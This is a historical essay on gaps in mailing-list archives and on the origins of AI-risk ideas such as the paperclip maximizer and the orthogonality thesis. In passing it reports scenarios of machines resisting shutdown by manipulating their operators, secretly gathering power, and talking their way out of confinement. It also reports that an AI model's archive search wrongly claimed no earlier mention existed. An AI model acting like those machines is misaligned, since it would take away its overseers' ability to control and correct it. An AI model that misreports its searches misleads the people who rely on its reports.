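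This estimate can be too low or too high. If a server failed for a whole weekend, the replies sent that weekend were lost along with the messages they answered. Only later replies show that anything is missing, so the true loss is larger than the estimate. But some people replied publicly to private emails or to messages from other lists, and the estimate wrongly counts those originals as lost from the archive. The estimate also leaves out messages that nobody answered, which may well include ideas that were ahead of their time.

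Letters have the same one-sided gaps. The Finnish senator Leo Mechelin kept his incoming mail, and 12,129 letters to him survive, but Pikkanen and colleagues found only 2,270 that he sent. If he answered most of his correspondents, thousands of his letters must be missing.

Another method compares two copies of the same archive. Suppose one copy has 900 messages, the other has 800, and 720 are in both. The second copy therefore has 80% of the messages in the first. If it also has 80% of all the messages people sent, its 800 messages imply a total of 1,000. The same sum in one line is

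900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000.

Together the two copies hold 980 different messages, so about 20 are missing from both.

The method depends on the copies being independent, meaning that a message's presence in one makes it no more likely to be in the other. A mirror is not independent of the archive it was copied from. If somebody copied 800 messages from an archive of 900, all 800 will be in both, and the formula will give a total of 900, so the archive will look complete however many messages were lost before the copying began. The same would happen with Dai's mirror and the archive he copied it from, and with most pairs of public copies of the Extropians list.

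A better comparison would be between the server's archive and a subscriber's own saved mail. If Max More's private collection still exists, it should overlap with the public archive from July 1996 to June 1999, and comparing the two would give a reasonable estimate of what the public archive is missing from that period. The estimate would still be imperfect, because a message that the server failed to send out would be in neither copy, and subscribers may have deleted mail they found dull.

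### Lost medieval books as a guide

Scholars of medieval literature have a similar problem on a larger scale, and some have borrowed a solution from ecology. An ecologist who surveys a forest never sees every species, but can estimate how many are still unseen from the number seen only rarely. If many species have been seen only once, the survey has probably missed many others, but few are probably left to find once nearly every recorded species has been seen several times.

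Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, applied this reasoning to medieval tales of heroes and knights in six languages. They treated each work as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. Of the 799 works they counted, 326 survive in a single manuscript and 143 in exactly two. Their estimator, called Chao1, squares the first number and divides it by twice the second:

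326² / (2 × 143) ≈ 372.

Adding these 372 unseen works to the 799 known ones gives a total of about 1,170, of which 68% survive. An extension of the method suggests there were once about 40,600 manuscripts. We have 3,648 of them, or 9%.

| Language | Works known | Estimated share of works surviving | Estimated share of manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 39% | 5% |
| Dutch | 75 | 49% | 8% |
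| French | 222 | 54% | 5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 77% | 17% |
| German | 128 | 79% | 15% |
| Irish | 188 | 81% | 19% |

Works survive more often than manuscripts, which is encouraging for historians of ideas. A work survives if a single copy does, so a literature can lose nine-tenths of its manuscripts and still keep most of its stories. How many works survive depends on how evenly the copies were spread among them. Kestemont and colleagues found that Irish and Icelandic scribes copied works fairly evenly, whereas French had many works with few copies each, which made them easier to lose. By analogy, an idea that many Extropians repeated has probably survived even if most of their messages have not, and the ideas most at risk are those that one person raised once.

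Other studies give good reason to take the medieval figures seriously. Earlier researchers checked which books listed in medieval library catalogues still exist and arrived at a manuscript survival rate of about 7%, close to the new estimate. *Modeling the Invisible* (Macedo, 2025) applied the unseen-species method to chivalric works from Spain and Portugal and found a similar rate for documents, about 8%, though only about 40% of works seem to have survived.

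Still, Chao1 estimates the smallest number of lost works consistent with the counts, so the true losses may be greater. In *On the Transmission of Texts*, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025) also object that it treats manuscripts from very different dates as equivalent, although scribes were copying some while others were being destroyed. In their own model, each manuscript has a small chance of being copied and a small chance of being lost at every step. After 250 simulated years, copying stops and losses continue for another 250. For French chivalric tales, the model estimates losses of up to 60% of texts and 99% of manuscripts, broadly in line with the unseen-species estimate.

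The two approaches no longer agreed when applied to older material. In *Transmission and Survival of Iberian Patristic Texts (3rd–5th Centuries)*, Guidi, Moins and Camps (2025) used both on the writings of early Christian authors from Spain and Portugal, which scribes went on copying for about a thousand years. The share of texts surviving was below 67% and might be nearer 20%. Guidi and colleagues suspect that the longer period is the reason.

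The method Kestemont and colleagues used on manuscripts transfers poorly to mailing lists. A historian could treat each idea as a species and each message about it as a sighting, but the method assumes that sightings are independent, and emails come in threads. One person's idea may appear in ten messages on the same afternoon because nine people quoted it, and all ten will survive or disappear together. Kestemont and colleagues could reasonably say that such clumping was very rare among their manuscripts. They also had scholarly catalogues that listed which work each manuscript contained, and no such catalogue exists for ideas.

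A more basic problem is that the Extropians archive has lost nearly everything from before July 1996 and perhaps very little from the years after. Suppose the later part were complete, with 300 ideas that appear once and 100 that appear twice. The Chao1 estimate would be 450 lost ideas, even though none were lost and the 300 were just unpopular. One could defend that figure only by counting ideas that subscribers had but never posted.

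The method seems well suited to estimating how many messages from the private years are missing. If several former subscribers found and pooled their old mail, historians could treat each message as a species and each person's copy as a sighting. Many messages kept by only one person would mean that many more were still missing. The collections would have to be separate, since two people who had exchanged backups would count as one.

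### Checking the lists against print

Part of the theory behind Chao1 is a formula by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Good was also one of the first people to write about superintelligent machines. His work on them appeared in print, and many libraries hold copies, so the loss of one hardly matters.

This makes print a useful check on the online record. If an idea appeared in a paper published in 1970, nobody on a mailing list in 1998 was the first to have it, however early their message looks in the archive. Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, stops at 1993, so all its material predates the public archive.

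Good has three entries. In 1959 he wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. The result could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Much of the later argument on SL4 was about how to do that.

In 1970 Good considered the suggestion that people could simply switch a dangerous machine off. He thought the machine could prevent this by offering its employers reasonable advice. It could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and suggest paying them well. It could then replace them with robots, and later have its opponents mocked as "Ludditeniks". Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.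 He also called for an association to study the subject and hoped that safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. In his third entry, from 1982, he raised the possibility of building the machine first and then asking it to solve the problems of ethics.

Besides these and Turing's prediction of 1951, the timeline lists the following works:

| Year | Author | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler | Machines will displace people, who should destroy them first |
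| 1921 | Karel Čapek | Robots exterminate humanity (a play) |
| 1947 | Jack Williamson | Machines told to protect people take over their lives (a story) |
| 1948–49 | John von Neumann | Above a certain complexity, machines could build better machines |
| 1966 | D. F. Jones; Cade | Rivalry between nations leads to rule by one machine (Jones's version is a novel) |
| 1974 | Julius Lukasiewicz | People cannot predict what a far cleverer machine would do |
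| 1977 | Thomas Ryan | A program fakes its own death and gathers power in secret (a novel) |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec | People need intelligent machines to survive other disasters, despite the danger |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | A superintelligence would talk its way out of confinement |

Printed sources can correct dates inferred from an archive. We could not date Vinge's argument earlier than July 1996 from the Extropians archive alone, even if subscribers had been discussing it for years. His paper shows that the idea was available by 1993.

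An idea can also be older than its print date. One reader of Muehlhauser's timeline noted that von Neumann gave the first of his lectures in 1948, though it was not published until 1951. Another comment pointed to a hint of Good's intelligence explosion in something Good wrote in 1951, eight years before Muehlhauser's entry. Muehlhauser hoped the timeline would help people judge how often others reach the same conclusions independently, but an early print date does not show whether anyone on the lists had read the work.

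The timeline was also selective, since Muehlhauser was looking for early versions of ideas he already knew. He labelled the 1977 novel with "the treacherous turn", a phrase from Bostrom's then-unpublished *Superintelligence*. When a reader questioned whether the work had been worth his time, he said there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but he had not found one. Perhaps the old authors had no such ideas, but one would also expect a search for familiar ideas to miss them.

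### The missing sceptics

Another reader complained that the timeline left out all the intelligent people who doubted these ideas, and called it "a cherry picked set". Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the ideas before 1993, particularly "foom", slang for a machine improving itself explosively fast. The reader answered that nobody bothers to criticise an idea until it is popular, and compared the question to asking who criticised God before there were believers. Muehlhauser said he was only pointing out where his timeline ended, and invited the reader to send him any earlier criticism, but none of the replies named any.

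The reader had a point about the record, since people who think an idea is silly mostly do not write about it. Their opinion is lost at the second filter, before there is a message to store. But Muehlhauser's request was fair, because he could not include documents nobody had found.

One such document is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a warning about learning machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in *Science* in May 1960. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he had adapted it from a speech he gave in late 1959. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes its central example, a machine that controls nuclear weapons, follows the rules of its war game and wins a nominal victory at the cost of human survival. Wiener added that people might not know when to switch such a machine off until it was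 too late.

Four months later Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had taught a computer to beat him at checkers, argued the opposite in the same journal. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces. He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were its programmer's, or followed from them.

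Samuel also considered machines that design better machines, the central idea of "foom". *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune* magazine, reported that he expected programs to tell one machine how to design and build a more powerful one. He did not think this would put machines in charge, because people would first have to understand the process well enough to explain it to the machines. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but thought the chance of building one was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

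Muehlhauser's timeline omits both Wiener's article and Samuel's answer. Neither was lost, since *Science* is in every large library, and a LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes how strongly Wiener's concerns overlap with the site's. Samuel's absence is easier to explain than Wiener's, because Muehlhauser was collecting new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, and someone who denies the danger is less likely to supply them.

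The omission makes the early believers look more isolated than they were. Hong describes a decade in which critics of technology, economists and film-makers argued publicly about machines escaping human control. By 1961 the fear was familiar enough for Felicia Lamport to write a comic poem about it, with a pun on Wiener's name. The timeline has only two entries for the 1960s, both under 1966.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a set of comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears largely unjustified. The text survives as a file in an online archive of old backup tapes from Stanford's AI laboratory. The backup included everything on the machine, so the file was saved whether or not anyone found it interesting.

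## Searching for the first mention of the paperclip maximizer

A first-mention search is an attempt to find the earliest surviving use of a word or idea. The historian chooses the wordings to look for, searches every archive that might contain them, dates each result, checks whether any of the texts had earlier drafts, and decides what to conclude if nothing older turns up. For the paperclip maximizer, such searches have found two texts from 2003, one by Yudkowsky and one by Bostrom. Most of the remaining dispute is about earlier drafts and what the lack of older results means.

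### How the search works

Searches for the paperclip maximizer need to cover several spellings. In an SL4 thread from February 2004, Yudkowsky wrote "paperclips" and Keith Henson, another subscriber, wrote "paper clips", so a search for one spelling could miss messages that use only the other. The hyphenated form and slang such as "paperclipper" are also worth trying. The researcher then has to discard messages about stationery and about the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office that inspired LessWrong members to call the imaginary machine "Clippy".

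This search finds only people who used paperclips as their example, so it can miss earlier versions of the same idea. Yudkowsky's message of October 2000 already mentions Minsky's machine, whose harmless-sounding goal leads to disaster. Whoever first used paperclips deserves credit for a very successful illustration, but not for the idea itself.

Drafts matter because some kinds of text take longer to become public than others. People usually send an email on the day they write it, but a conference paper may not appear until months after it was written. If historians compare only the dates on which texts became public, they favour people who wrote emails over people who wrote papers.

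The absence of paperclips from an early message is hard to interpret. *HUMOR* (Yudkowsky, 2003), sent to SL4 on 2 October 2003, lists 28 comic ways for a Friendly AI to go wrong in a role-playing game. In one, the AI takes every spoken request literally and grants it as a wish. In another, it announces that its microscopic machines will permeate the Earth in seven minutes, and seven minutes later nothing happens. None of the 28 mentions paperclips. Someone who read only this message might conclude that Yudkowsky had not thought of them yet, but he had used the example nearly seven months earlier.

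How much silence proves depends largely on how good the search was. Suppose, with invented figures, that Yudkowsky's memory of an older paperclip message makes it an even bet that he sent one. Suppose also that a search would miss such a message 30% of the time, because the archive had lost it or the search tool failed. If the search finds nothing, the chance that he sent one falls from 50% to 23%:

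(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.23.

If the search would miss only one such message in twenty, the chance would fall to about 5%.

### The two texts of 2003

The earliest known mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He was worried about hostile AIs that would have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid to us only because we judge it with a complete human morality. In the same thread he gave AIXI-tl, Marcus Hutter's theoretical AI design, as an example of a mind that would be extremely effective and hostile without being conscious. He did not explain the paperclips or present them as a new idea.

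Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the example twice. He first gave making "as many paperclips as possible" as an arbitrary goal that a superintelligence might have and would resist any attempt to change. He later described how a well-meaning team of programmers might make a serious mistake in designing the machine's goals, leading it to turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Although Yudkowsky's mention is the earliest that survives, this is the first surviving account of how such a machine might arise and what it would do.

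Bostrom did not credit anyone for the paperclip example, although he cited Yudkowsky twice in the same paper, once for an experiment on whether a confined AI could talk its way out and once for the idea that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness.

In a February 2018 interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, which appears in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), Yudkowsky said that the example was his, as far as he knew. He explained that people had searched the archives of the mailing list where it plausibly began, and "if it originated there, then I was the first one to say 'paperclips.'" Because his claim rests on the archive as well as his memory, it should not count as independent evidence alongside the March 2003 message.

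In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message, which he thought he had sent to the Extropians list or SL4. He remembered writing about "losing control of an AI's utility function" (the measure of what it is trying to achieve) and ending up with an AI that wanted molecules shaped like paperclips. The known sentence from March 2003 mentions neither the loss of control nor the molecules, so he probably meant a different message. There is no public sign that anyone has found it.

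### When Bostrom wrote his paper

Internet Archive snapshots often provide a date bracket for a text on a web page, meaning the earliest and latest dates it could have appeared. The snapshot of Bostrom's homepage from 29 July 2003 does not list the paper, but the one from 5 August does, so he added it during that week. This fits the dates of the conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, where he presented the paper (28 July to 2 August). Yudkowsky's message is four and a half to five months older than the listing.

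The bracket shows when Bostrom linked to the paper, not when he wrote it. He might have put the file on his server earlier, or emailed drafts to friends. The conference schedule is a bigger difficulty, because organisers usually want papers months in advance, and the conference opened about four and a half months after Yudkowsky's message. If the full text was due before the message, Bostrom had already finished the paper when Yudkowsky sent it. If the text was due in May, Bostrom could have read the message and borrowed the example in the roughly two months before the deadline. The call for papers might settle this, but neither side of the dispute seems to have produced it.

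Bostrom's reference list dates Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, although it came out in 2001. Bostrom probably took the later year from the website when he consulted it, in which case he was still working on his references in January 2003 or later. This is only a weak clue to when he thought of the paperclips, because he could have done so well before he finished the references.

The deadline matters less if Bostrom added the paperclip passages late. A note on his site describes the online text of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as "a slightly revised version" of the one in the printed conference volume, so someone should check whether the passages also appear in the printed version, on pages 12 to 17. PhilPapers, an index of philosophy papers, has another copy with the same two passages. Its links are older, and it has "perseveres" where the site has the correct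 "preserves", so it seems to predate the text now on his site, but it may not predate August 2003.

### Checking a search by an AI model

Much of this chronology comes from a 2026 search by Claude, the AI model that also wrote much of the Extropians explorer. A LessWrong user asked Claude to research the dates and posted its report. Claude reported searching the Extropians archive and all 21,302 messages in the SL4 archive, and finding no mention of paperclips before March 2003.

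Several of its claims can be compared with the original documents.

| Claude's claim | Document | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom cites Yudkowsky twice but credits nobody for the paperclips | Bostrom's notes and references | Correct |
| The paper belongs to a 2003 conference volume | Note on Bostrom's site | Correct, but the note does not give the conference dates |
| Bostrom framed the example as a mistake by well-meaning programmers | Bostrom's paper | Correct for the second passage only |
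| The earliest discussion of paperclips on SL4 is from June 2004 | Yudkowsky's SL4 message of 15 February 2004 | Wrong by at least three and a half months |

The SL4 error matters most because it casts doubt on Claude's other statements about what the archives do not contain. Yudkowsky's message of February 2004 uses "paperclip" or "paperclips" seven times, including twice in text quoted from an earlier message. Its subject line is "Ethics was In defense of physics", so anyone who looked only at subject lines would have missed it. Claude did not say how it had searched or which wordings it had tried. We can't calculate an error rate from one miss, but Claude may have missed an earlier message too.

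It would be safer to download both archives and run an ordinary text search for every spelling. The search would be quick, other people could repeat it exactly, and it would not overlook a word that appears seven times. An AI model would still be useful for reading the results and discarding those about office supplies. Whoever runs the search should first test it on a message they know is in the archives.

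A search can find only what the archived copy contains. Yudkowsky's SL4 messages from 2003 and 2004 now end with the web address intelligence.org, but the older copy of Bostrom's paper gives the institute's address as singinst.org. Somebody almost certainly replaced the address throughout the SL4 archive when regenerating it in July 2013. The change does not affect the passages about paperclips, but it shows that the archived messages are not exactly what people sent.

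Claude also searched only two archives. It did not report searching Yudkowsky's earlier list for Singularitarians or any saved logs of SL4's live chats. The 2003 gap in the Extropians record probably covers the weeks when subscribers were most likely to discuss Bostrom's new paper, so a message saying where he got the example could have been lost. Yudkowsky's missing message is less likely to be from the list's private years, since his mistake in 1999 about when the list began suggests that he joined after they ended.

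### Five explanations

The surviving texts are compatible with at least five accounts of the paperclip maximizer's origin. More than one could be true, since Yudkowsky could have described the example in a message that is now lost and later discussed it with Bostrom.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky thought of it and Bostrom borrowed it | An earlier text by Yudkowsky, which Bostrom could have read | Yudkowsky's message is earlier, and Bostrom knew his work |
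| Bostrom thought of it and Yudkowsky borrowed it | A draft or talk by Bostrom from before 11 March 2003 | No such text has turned up, but the paper's submission date is unknown |
| It came from a private conversation | Two texts close together, with neither man crediting the other | The texts fit, but there is no record of the conversation |
| Each thought of it independently | Two texts that differ in wording and purpose | The wording is similar, and the purposes may differ |
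| Yudkowsky described it in a lost earlier message | A later mention that assumes readers know the example | The March mention has no explanation, but searches have found nothing earlier |

The LessWrong user who later asked Claude for help had first argued that the paperclip maximizer came from Bostrom. The user reasoned that Yudkowsky gave no context for the paperclips, so he might have been referring to Bostrom's paper. Yudkowsky might equally have been referring to an earlier message of his own. But the missing context is weak evidence for either, because readers can understand a machine that makes paperclips without any background.

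Bostrom cites Yudkowsky for other things in the same paper but doesn't credit him for the paperclip maximizer, which is slight evidence that he didn't deliberately borrow the idea. This evidence would be stronger if scholars normally cited passing remarks on mailing lists. Bostrom might also have read the idea somewhere and forgotten where.

Claude concluded that the two men were making different points and that this was consistent with independent invention. It is also consistent with borrowing, since people often borrow an example to make a new point, and the evidence that Yudkowsky's point was different comes mostly from what he said in 2018 and later. The resemblance between the texts seems like stronger evidence. Both describe a machine with a single-minded desire to manufacture an unlimited number of paperclips, they appeared within five months of each other, and the two men were on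 the same mailing list. Coincidence is possible because paperclips are an obvious choice for a trivial product, but independent invention looks like the least likely of the five.

A private conversation would explain the resemblance and the missing credit. It would also help explain why Anders Sandberg thought the idea might have been his. But almost any evidence would fit this explanation, and the wiki editor who credited conversations "circa 2003" did not cite a source in the entry.

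Yudkowsky therefore has a good claim to the first surviving mention, and a weaker claim to have thought of the example first. If someone found a Bostrom draft from before 11 March 2003 that mentioned paperclips, Bostrom would have the first surviving mention instead. Finding the message Yudkowsky remembers would strengthen his claim to have thought of the example first if it predated March 2003, but he may be remembering something he wrote later.

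### What the paperclips were supposed to show

Yudkowsky also says that people have misunderstood the example. In the popular version, somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and it obeys far too thoroughly. Researchers now call this an outer alignment failure, meaning that the designers gave the machine the wrong goal. In an inner alignment failure, the machine ends up with a different goal from the one the designers were aiming for. They might train a machine to be helpful and find that its only goal is to make some tiny pattern of molecules they had never thought of.

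In December 2018 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he had meant something like the second case. A superintelligence would end up with a goal that looks random to us, and the most efficient way to satisfy it would happen to be "tiny molecular structures resembling a paperclip". In October 2022 he called the lesson people draw from the popular version "false and not valuable".

The dispute over what kind of paperclips Yudkowsky meant is separate from the dispute over who mentioned them first. He could have been the first to mention paperclips and still have meant ordinary ones, or he could have taken the example from Bostrom and given it a new meaning.

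Yudkowsky's surviving messages from the time do little to support his later account. The sentence from March 2003 does not explain how the machine came to want paperclips. In the February 2004 thread, he was arguing that an AI spread across great distances need not conflict with itself, because its goal would stay the same everywhere. Henson objected that a machine that thought about what paper clips are for might switch to plastic, then to report covers, and eventually abandon paper altogether. Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" and added that anyone who wanted something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process". He seems to have meant real paperclips and a machine built to make them.

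A later definition, in the entry *Paperclip maximizer* by Yudkowsky and others, is just as literal. The machine's utility function depends on how many paperclips exist and how many seconds each one lasts. The definition doesn't specify how the machine acquired this goal, so it is compatible with either kind of failure.

Bostrom's paper is less clear than people on both sides tend to assume. He writes that the programmers "make a big mistake" in designing the AI's goal system, but not that they asked for paperclips, and a design mistake could produce a goal that nobody asked for. However, he ends the paragraph by warning readers to be careful what they wish for, which fits the outer reading better. Nobody orders a machine to make paperclips in either man's 2003 text. That part of the popular story seems to come from later retellings.

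Some indirect evidence supports Yudkowsky. His comic list of October 2003 includes an AI that grants wishes too literally, but also one that "locks onto a bizarre subculture" and spreads it across all of human space, which its programmers presumably did not intend. So he had accidental goals in mind that year, even if he did not connect them to paperclips. By 2008 he had also written about an AI "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces", which LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* quotes. Those faces resemble the tiny molecular paperclips he later described, and he may have combined the two examples in memory. He is the best witness to what he meant in 2003, but he gave his explanation fifteen years later, and it needs support from something he wrote at the time.

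### From paperclips to squiggles

The older wiki text, which LessWrong still has on a separate site, credits Bostrom with the first description and describes a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in its collection. Its list of related pages includes the literal definition that Yudkowsky helped write. The wiki was therefore still crediting Bostrom after that definition was written, which suggests that Yudkowsky had not noticed the credit or did not much mind it.

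Editors later renamed the entry "Squiggle Maximizer" and changed the machine's goal to "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". They also added a historical note, which at first presented inner alignment failure as the originally intended lesson. A later edit improved the note by adding "Yudkowsky has since stated" before this claim, so readers could see that it was his later testimony.

The edit history is easy to misread in plain-text copies of the Alignment Forum's version, which run deleted and inserted words together. In one line, a "(2003)" left over from the deleted credit to Bostrom alone makes the text seem to cite a joint paper, "Yudkowsky and Bostrom (2003)".

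The rewriting was also incomplete. In the version of LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* last edited on 5 April 2023, the machine's goal is squiggles in one paragraph, but in the next it improves its own intelligence to get more paperclips. The entry now credits Yudkowsky with the first mention, but it still quotes Bostrom's words about turning the Earth and space into paperclip factories, without his name beside them.

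The entry is also a label for related posts. More than twenty posts now filed under "Squiggle Maximizer" have some form of "paperclip" in their titles, and none has "squiggle". One, from July 2011, is called *Robopocalypse author cites Yudkowsky's paperclip scenario*, so at least one member linked the example to Yudkowsky long before the wiki did.

Some readers objected to the new name. One thought it might help to spread awareness of squiggles but argued that they are a different idea from the paperclip maximizer, despite their shared origin. Another complained that relabelling old posts had removed from the record the paperclip maximizer as people knew it.

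They have a good case. Even if Yudkowsky remembers his intentions perfectly, many people learned the literal version and wrote about it, and their posts are evidence of what they thought. The editors could reasonably reply that the old name encourages newcomers to think the danger lies only in careless instructions. But they could have dealt with that by keeping both 2003 texts, with their dates, in the paperclip entry and starting a separate squiggle entry with Yudkowsky's 2018 explanation.

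## Recognising the orthogonality thesis before it had a name

The orthogonality thesis takes its name from a paper Nick Bostrom published in 2012, so searching the Extropians messages of the 1990s for the phrase is unlikely to help. Searching for "orthogonal" alone can mislead, because the word can appear in arguments against the kind of worry that Bostrom's thesis supports. In *Thinking about the future*, Eric Forste (1996) wrote that the brightest people tend to run "many different orthogonal projects" at once. He expected a superintelligence to do the same, and thought people would therefore have little to fear from it.

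A historian looking for the thesis in messages from before 2012 has to read them with the idea in mind and decide whether each one expresses that idea or only a similar one.

### The thesis as Bostrom published it

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asks readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", so possible agents fill nearly the whole graph. For example, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

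Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to get what one wants. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and so highly intelligent in his sense of the word.

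Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that can rewrite itself and wants to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long. He also warns in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goals can be possible without being easy to build, so the thesis does not guarantee that designers could give a superintelligence a goal that respects humans.

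The obvious objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and then want to do it. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act without some desire, a machine could know what is right without wanting to do it. Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. The machine might have other desires strong enough to outweigh its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without acquiring the moral beliefs that would motivate it. It might even be so alien that it has nothing we would call a belief or a desire.

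Others took the objection more seriously. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a LessWrong summary of the philosopher's paper, presents a choice between Hume and Kant. If Kant was right, designers will have less control over a superintelligence's values, but a more rational machine will have better values.

### Four days in December 1998

Bostrom was arguing about this objection fourteen years earlier, in December 1998, when he was in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 19, was explaining to the Extropians why he wanted to bring about the Singularity. In *Singularity of another kind*, Paul Hughes (1998) quotes him as saying that he did not trust "the built-in human goal system", which served evolution's goals and not ours.

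Yudkowsky tried to derive a goal from logic instead. He argued that either every possible goal is worthless or at least one is worth something. If all are worthless, it makes no difference what anyone does, so people can ignore that possibility and act as if some goal is worthwhile. Nobody knows which goal that is, so he concluded that the sensible course is to create a superintelligence that can find out.

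On the morning of 4 December (the archive uses US Mountain Time), Bostrom attacked the premise that nobody knows what objective morality is. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If we already know some moral truths, one of them may be that people now alive should have a chance to survive the Singularity, and if waiting a year would greatly improve that chance, we ought to wait.

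Three hours later Yudkowsky replied that if saving people really was the moral thing to do, the superintelligences would be bound by the same reasoning. If they weren't bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying. So he was proposing to bet that intelligence brings morality with it, though he didn't claim to know this. One reason for the bet was that he thought humanity was more likely to destroy itself the longer it waited.

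Hal Finney joined in the same day. He suggested thinking of a moral system as a program that takes a situation and ranks the possible actions. There are infinitely many programs, so there are potentially infinitely many moral systems, and he asked what could single out one of them as absolute. Yudkowsky answered that he defined moral systems in almost the same way. He hoped there was a correct one, but on whether there really was, he said, "The only honest answer is 'I don't know'."

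Bostrom's next contribution, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in his reply of 6 December, is the closest to the 2012 thesis. "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral," Bostrom wrote. He noted that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and did not see why this should become impossible above a certain threshold of intelligence. He thought a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad, but whether it would act on that knowledge was "a different question". He concluded that designers should build in strong moral drives, preferably tied to a moral system that values human survival.

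Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". The designers might get the values wrong, or two of the values might conflict. If the definition of "human" was too rigid, the machine might keep people alive for trillions of years while forbidding them to change themselves, even to relieve their boredom. He wanted the machine to look for "*correct* answers, not a particular set of answers". He thought a machine that reasoned its way towards the truth had some chance of cancelling out its makers' errors, whereas one with fixed values might amplify them.

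He put the chance that constraints on an AI could lead to "paradise" rather than extermination at 1%. People would also have to stop enhancing human intelligence or put the same constraints on themselves, and making those constraints last would be a hundred times less likely again, or one chance in ten thousand. He thought that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death. Yudkowsky had sent a much milder reply 38 minutes earlier, saying that he and Bostrom were "basically in agreement" about how certain anyone needs to be to debate morality.

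The next day another subscriber, Billy Brown, agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody could impose lasting constraints on a machine that rewrote itself (Brown, 1998). He therefore proposed building an AI that would not be conscious or improve itself. It would have "a single arbitrary top-level goal" and stop running once it had achieved that goal.

Bostrom (1998) replied to Yudkowsky that evening (1.15 a.m. on 8 December in London). He did not dispute the quotation and restated his view in more detail, which is good evidence that Yudkowsky had quoted him fairly. He argued that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good" and "right". The designers' job was to define a moral system that valued human survival and give the machine a strong desire to live by it. If they got it wrong, "possibly we're fucked", but he thought the risk was slim and that safeguards could reduce it, such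 as a clause letting humans overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. Even if it were slightly immoral to favour human survival, he would still do so, "simply because we want to survive".

Yudkowsky had demanded an immediate discussion of how to control a superintelligence. Bostrom called it an interesting topic and hoped to write a paper on it over Christmas. His 2003 paper, which includes the paperclip example, covers similar ground, but whether it grew out of that plan is a guess. On 8 December Bostrom told another subscriber that the trick was to choose the machines' values so that they "wouldn't *want* to hurt us".

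Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's early positions may surprise readers who know their later work. Bostrom claimed that intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives, but he thought it would be fairly easy to install them. Yudkowsky argued vividly that a small mistake in specifying values could be horrible, and therefore recommended not specifying them. In a 2012 footnote on the difficulty of giving a machine the right values, Bostrom refers readers to Yudkowsky.

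### The "Posthuman mind control" thread

The argument resumed in February 1999, when Brown objected to a proposal in the transhumanists' FAQ to program posthuman minds with a moral code. He called this mind control and expected it to fail, because a superintelligence would eventually escape its programming.

Bostrom replied on 23 February that parents give their children values all the time, and that choosing a new mind's values wrongs nobody because nobody exists yet to be coerced. He added that the machine would not try to escape its values, since a being with a certain fundamental value does not, "per definition", want to change it. The next day Bostrom wrote that designers would just be selecting human-friendly values instead of "indifferent or hostile" ones. Brown offered a compromise, in which the machines would thoroughly understand human moral codes and respect them. Bostrom answered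 that "understanding is not enough; the will must also be there."

Den Otter, another sceptical subscriber, did not share Brown's moral objection. Den Otter thought a rational egoist could accept the programming, but questioned whether anyone could control a posthuman.

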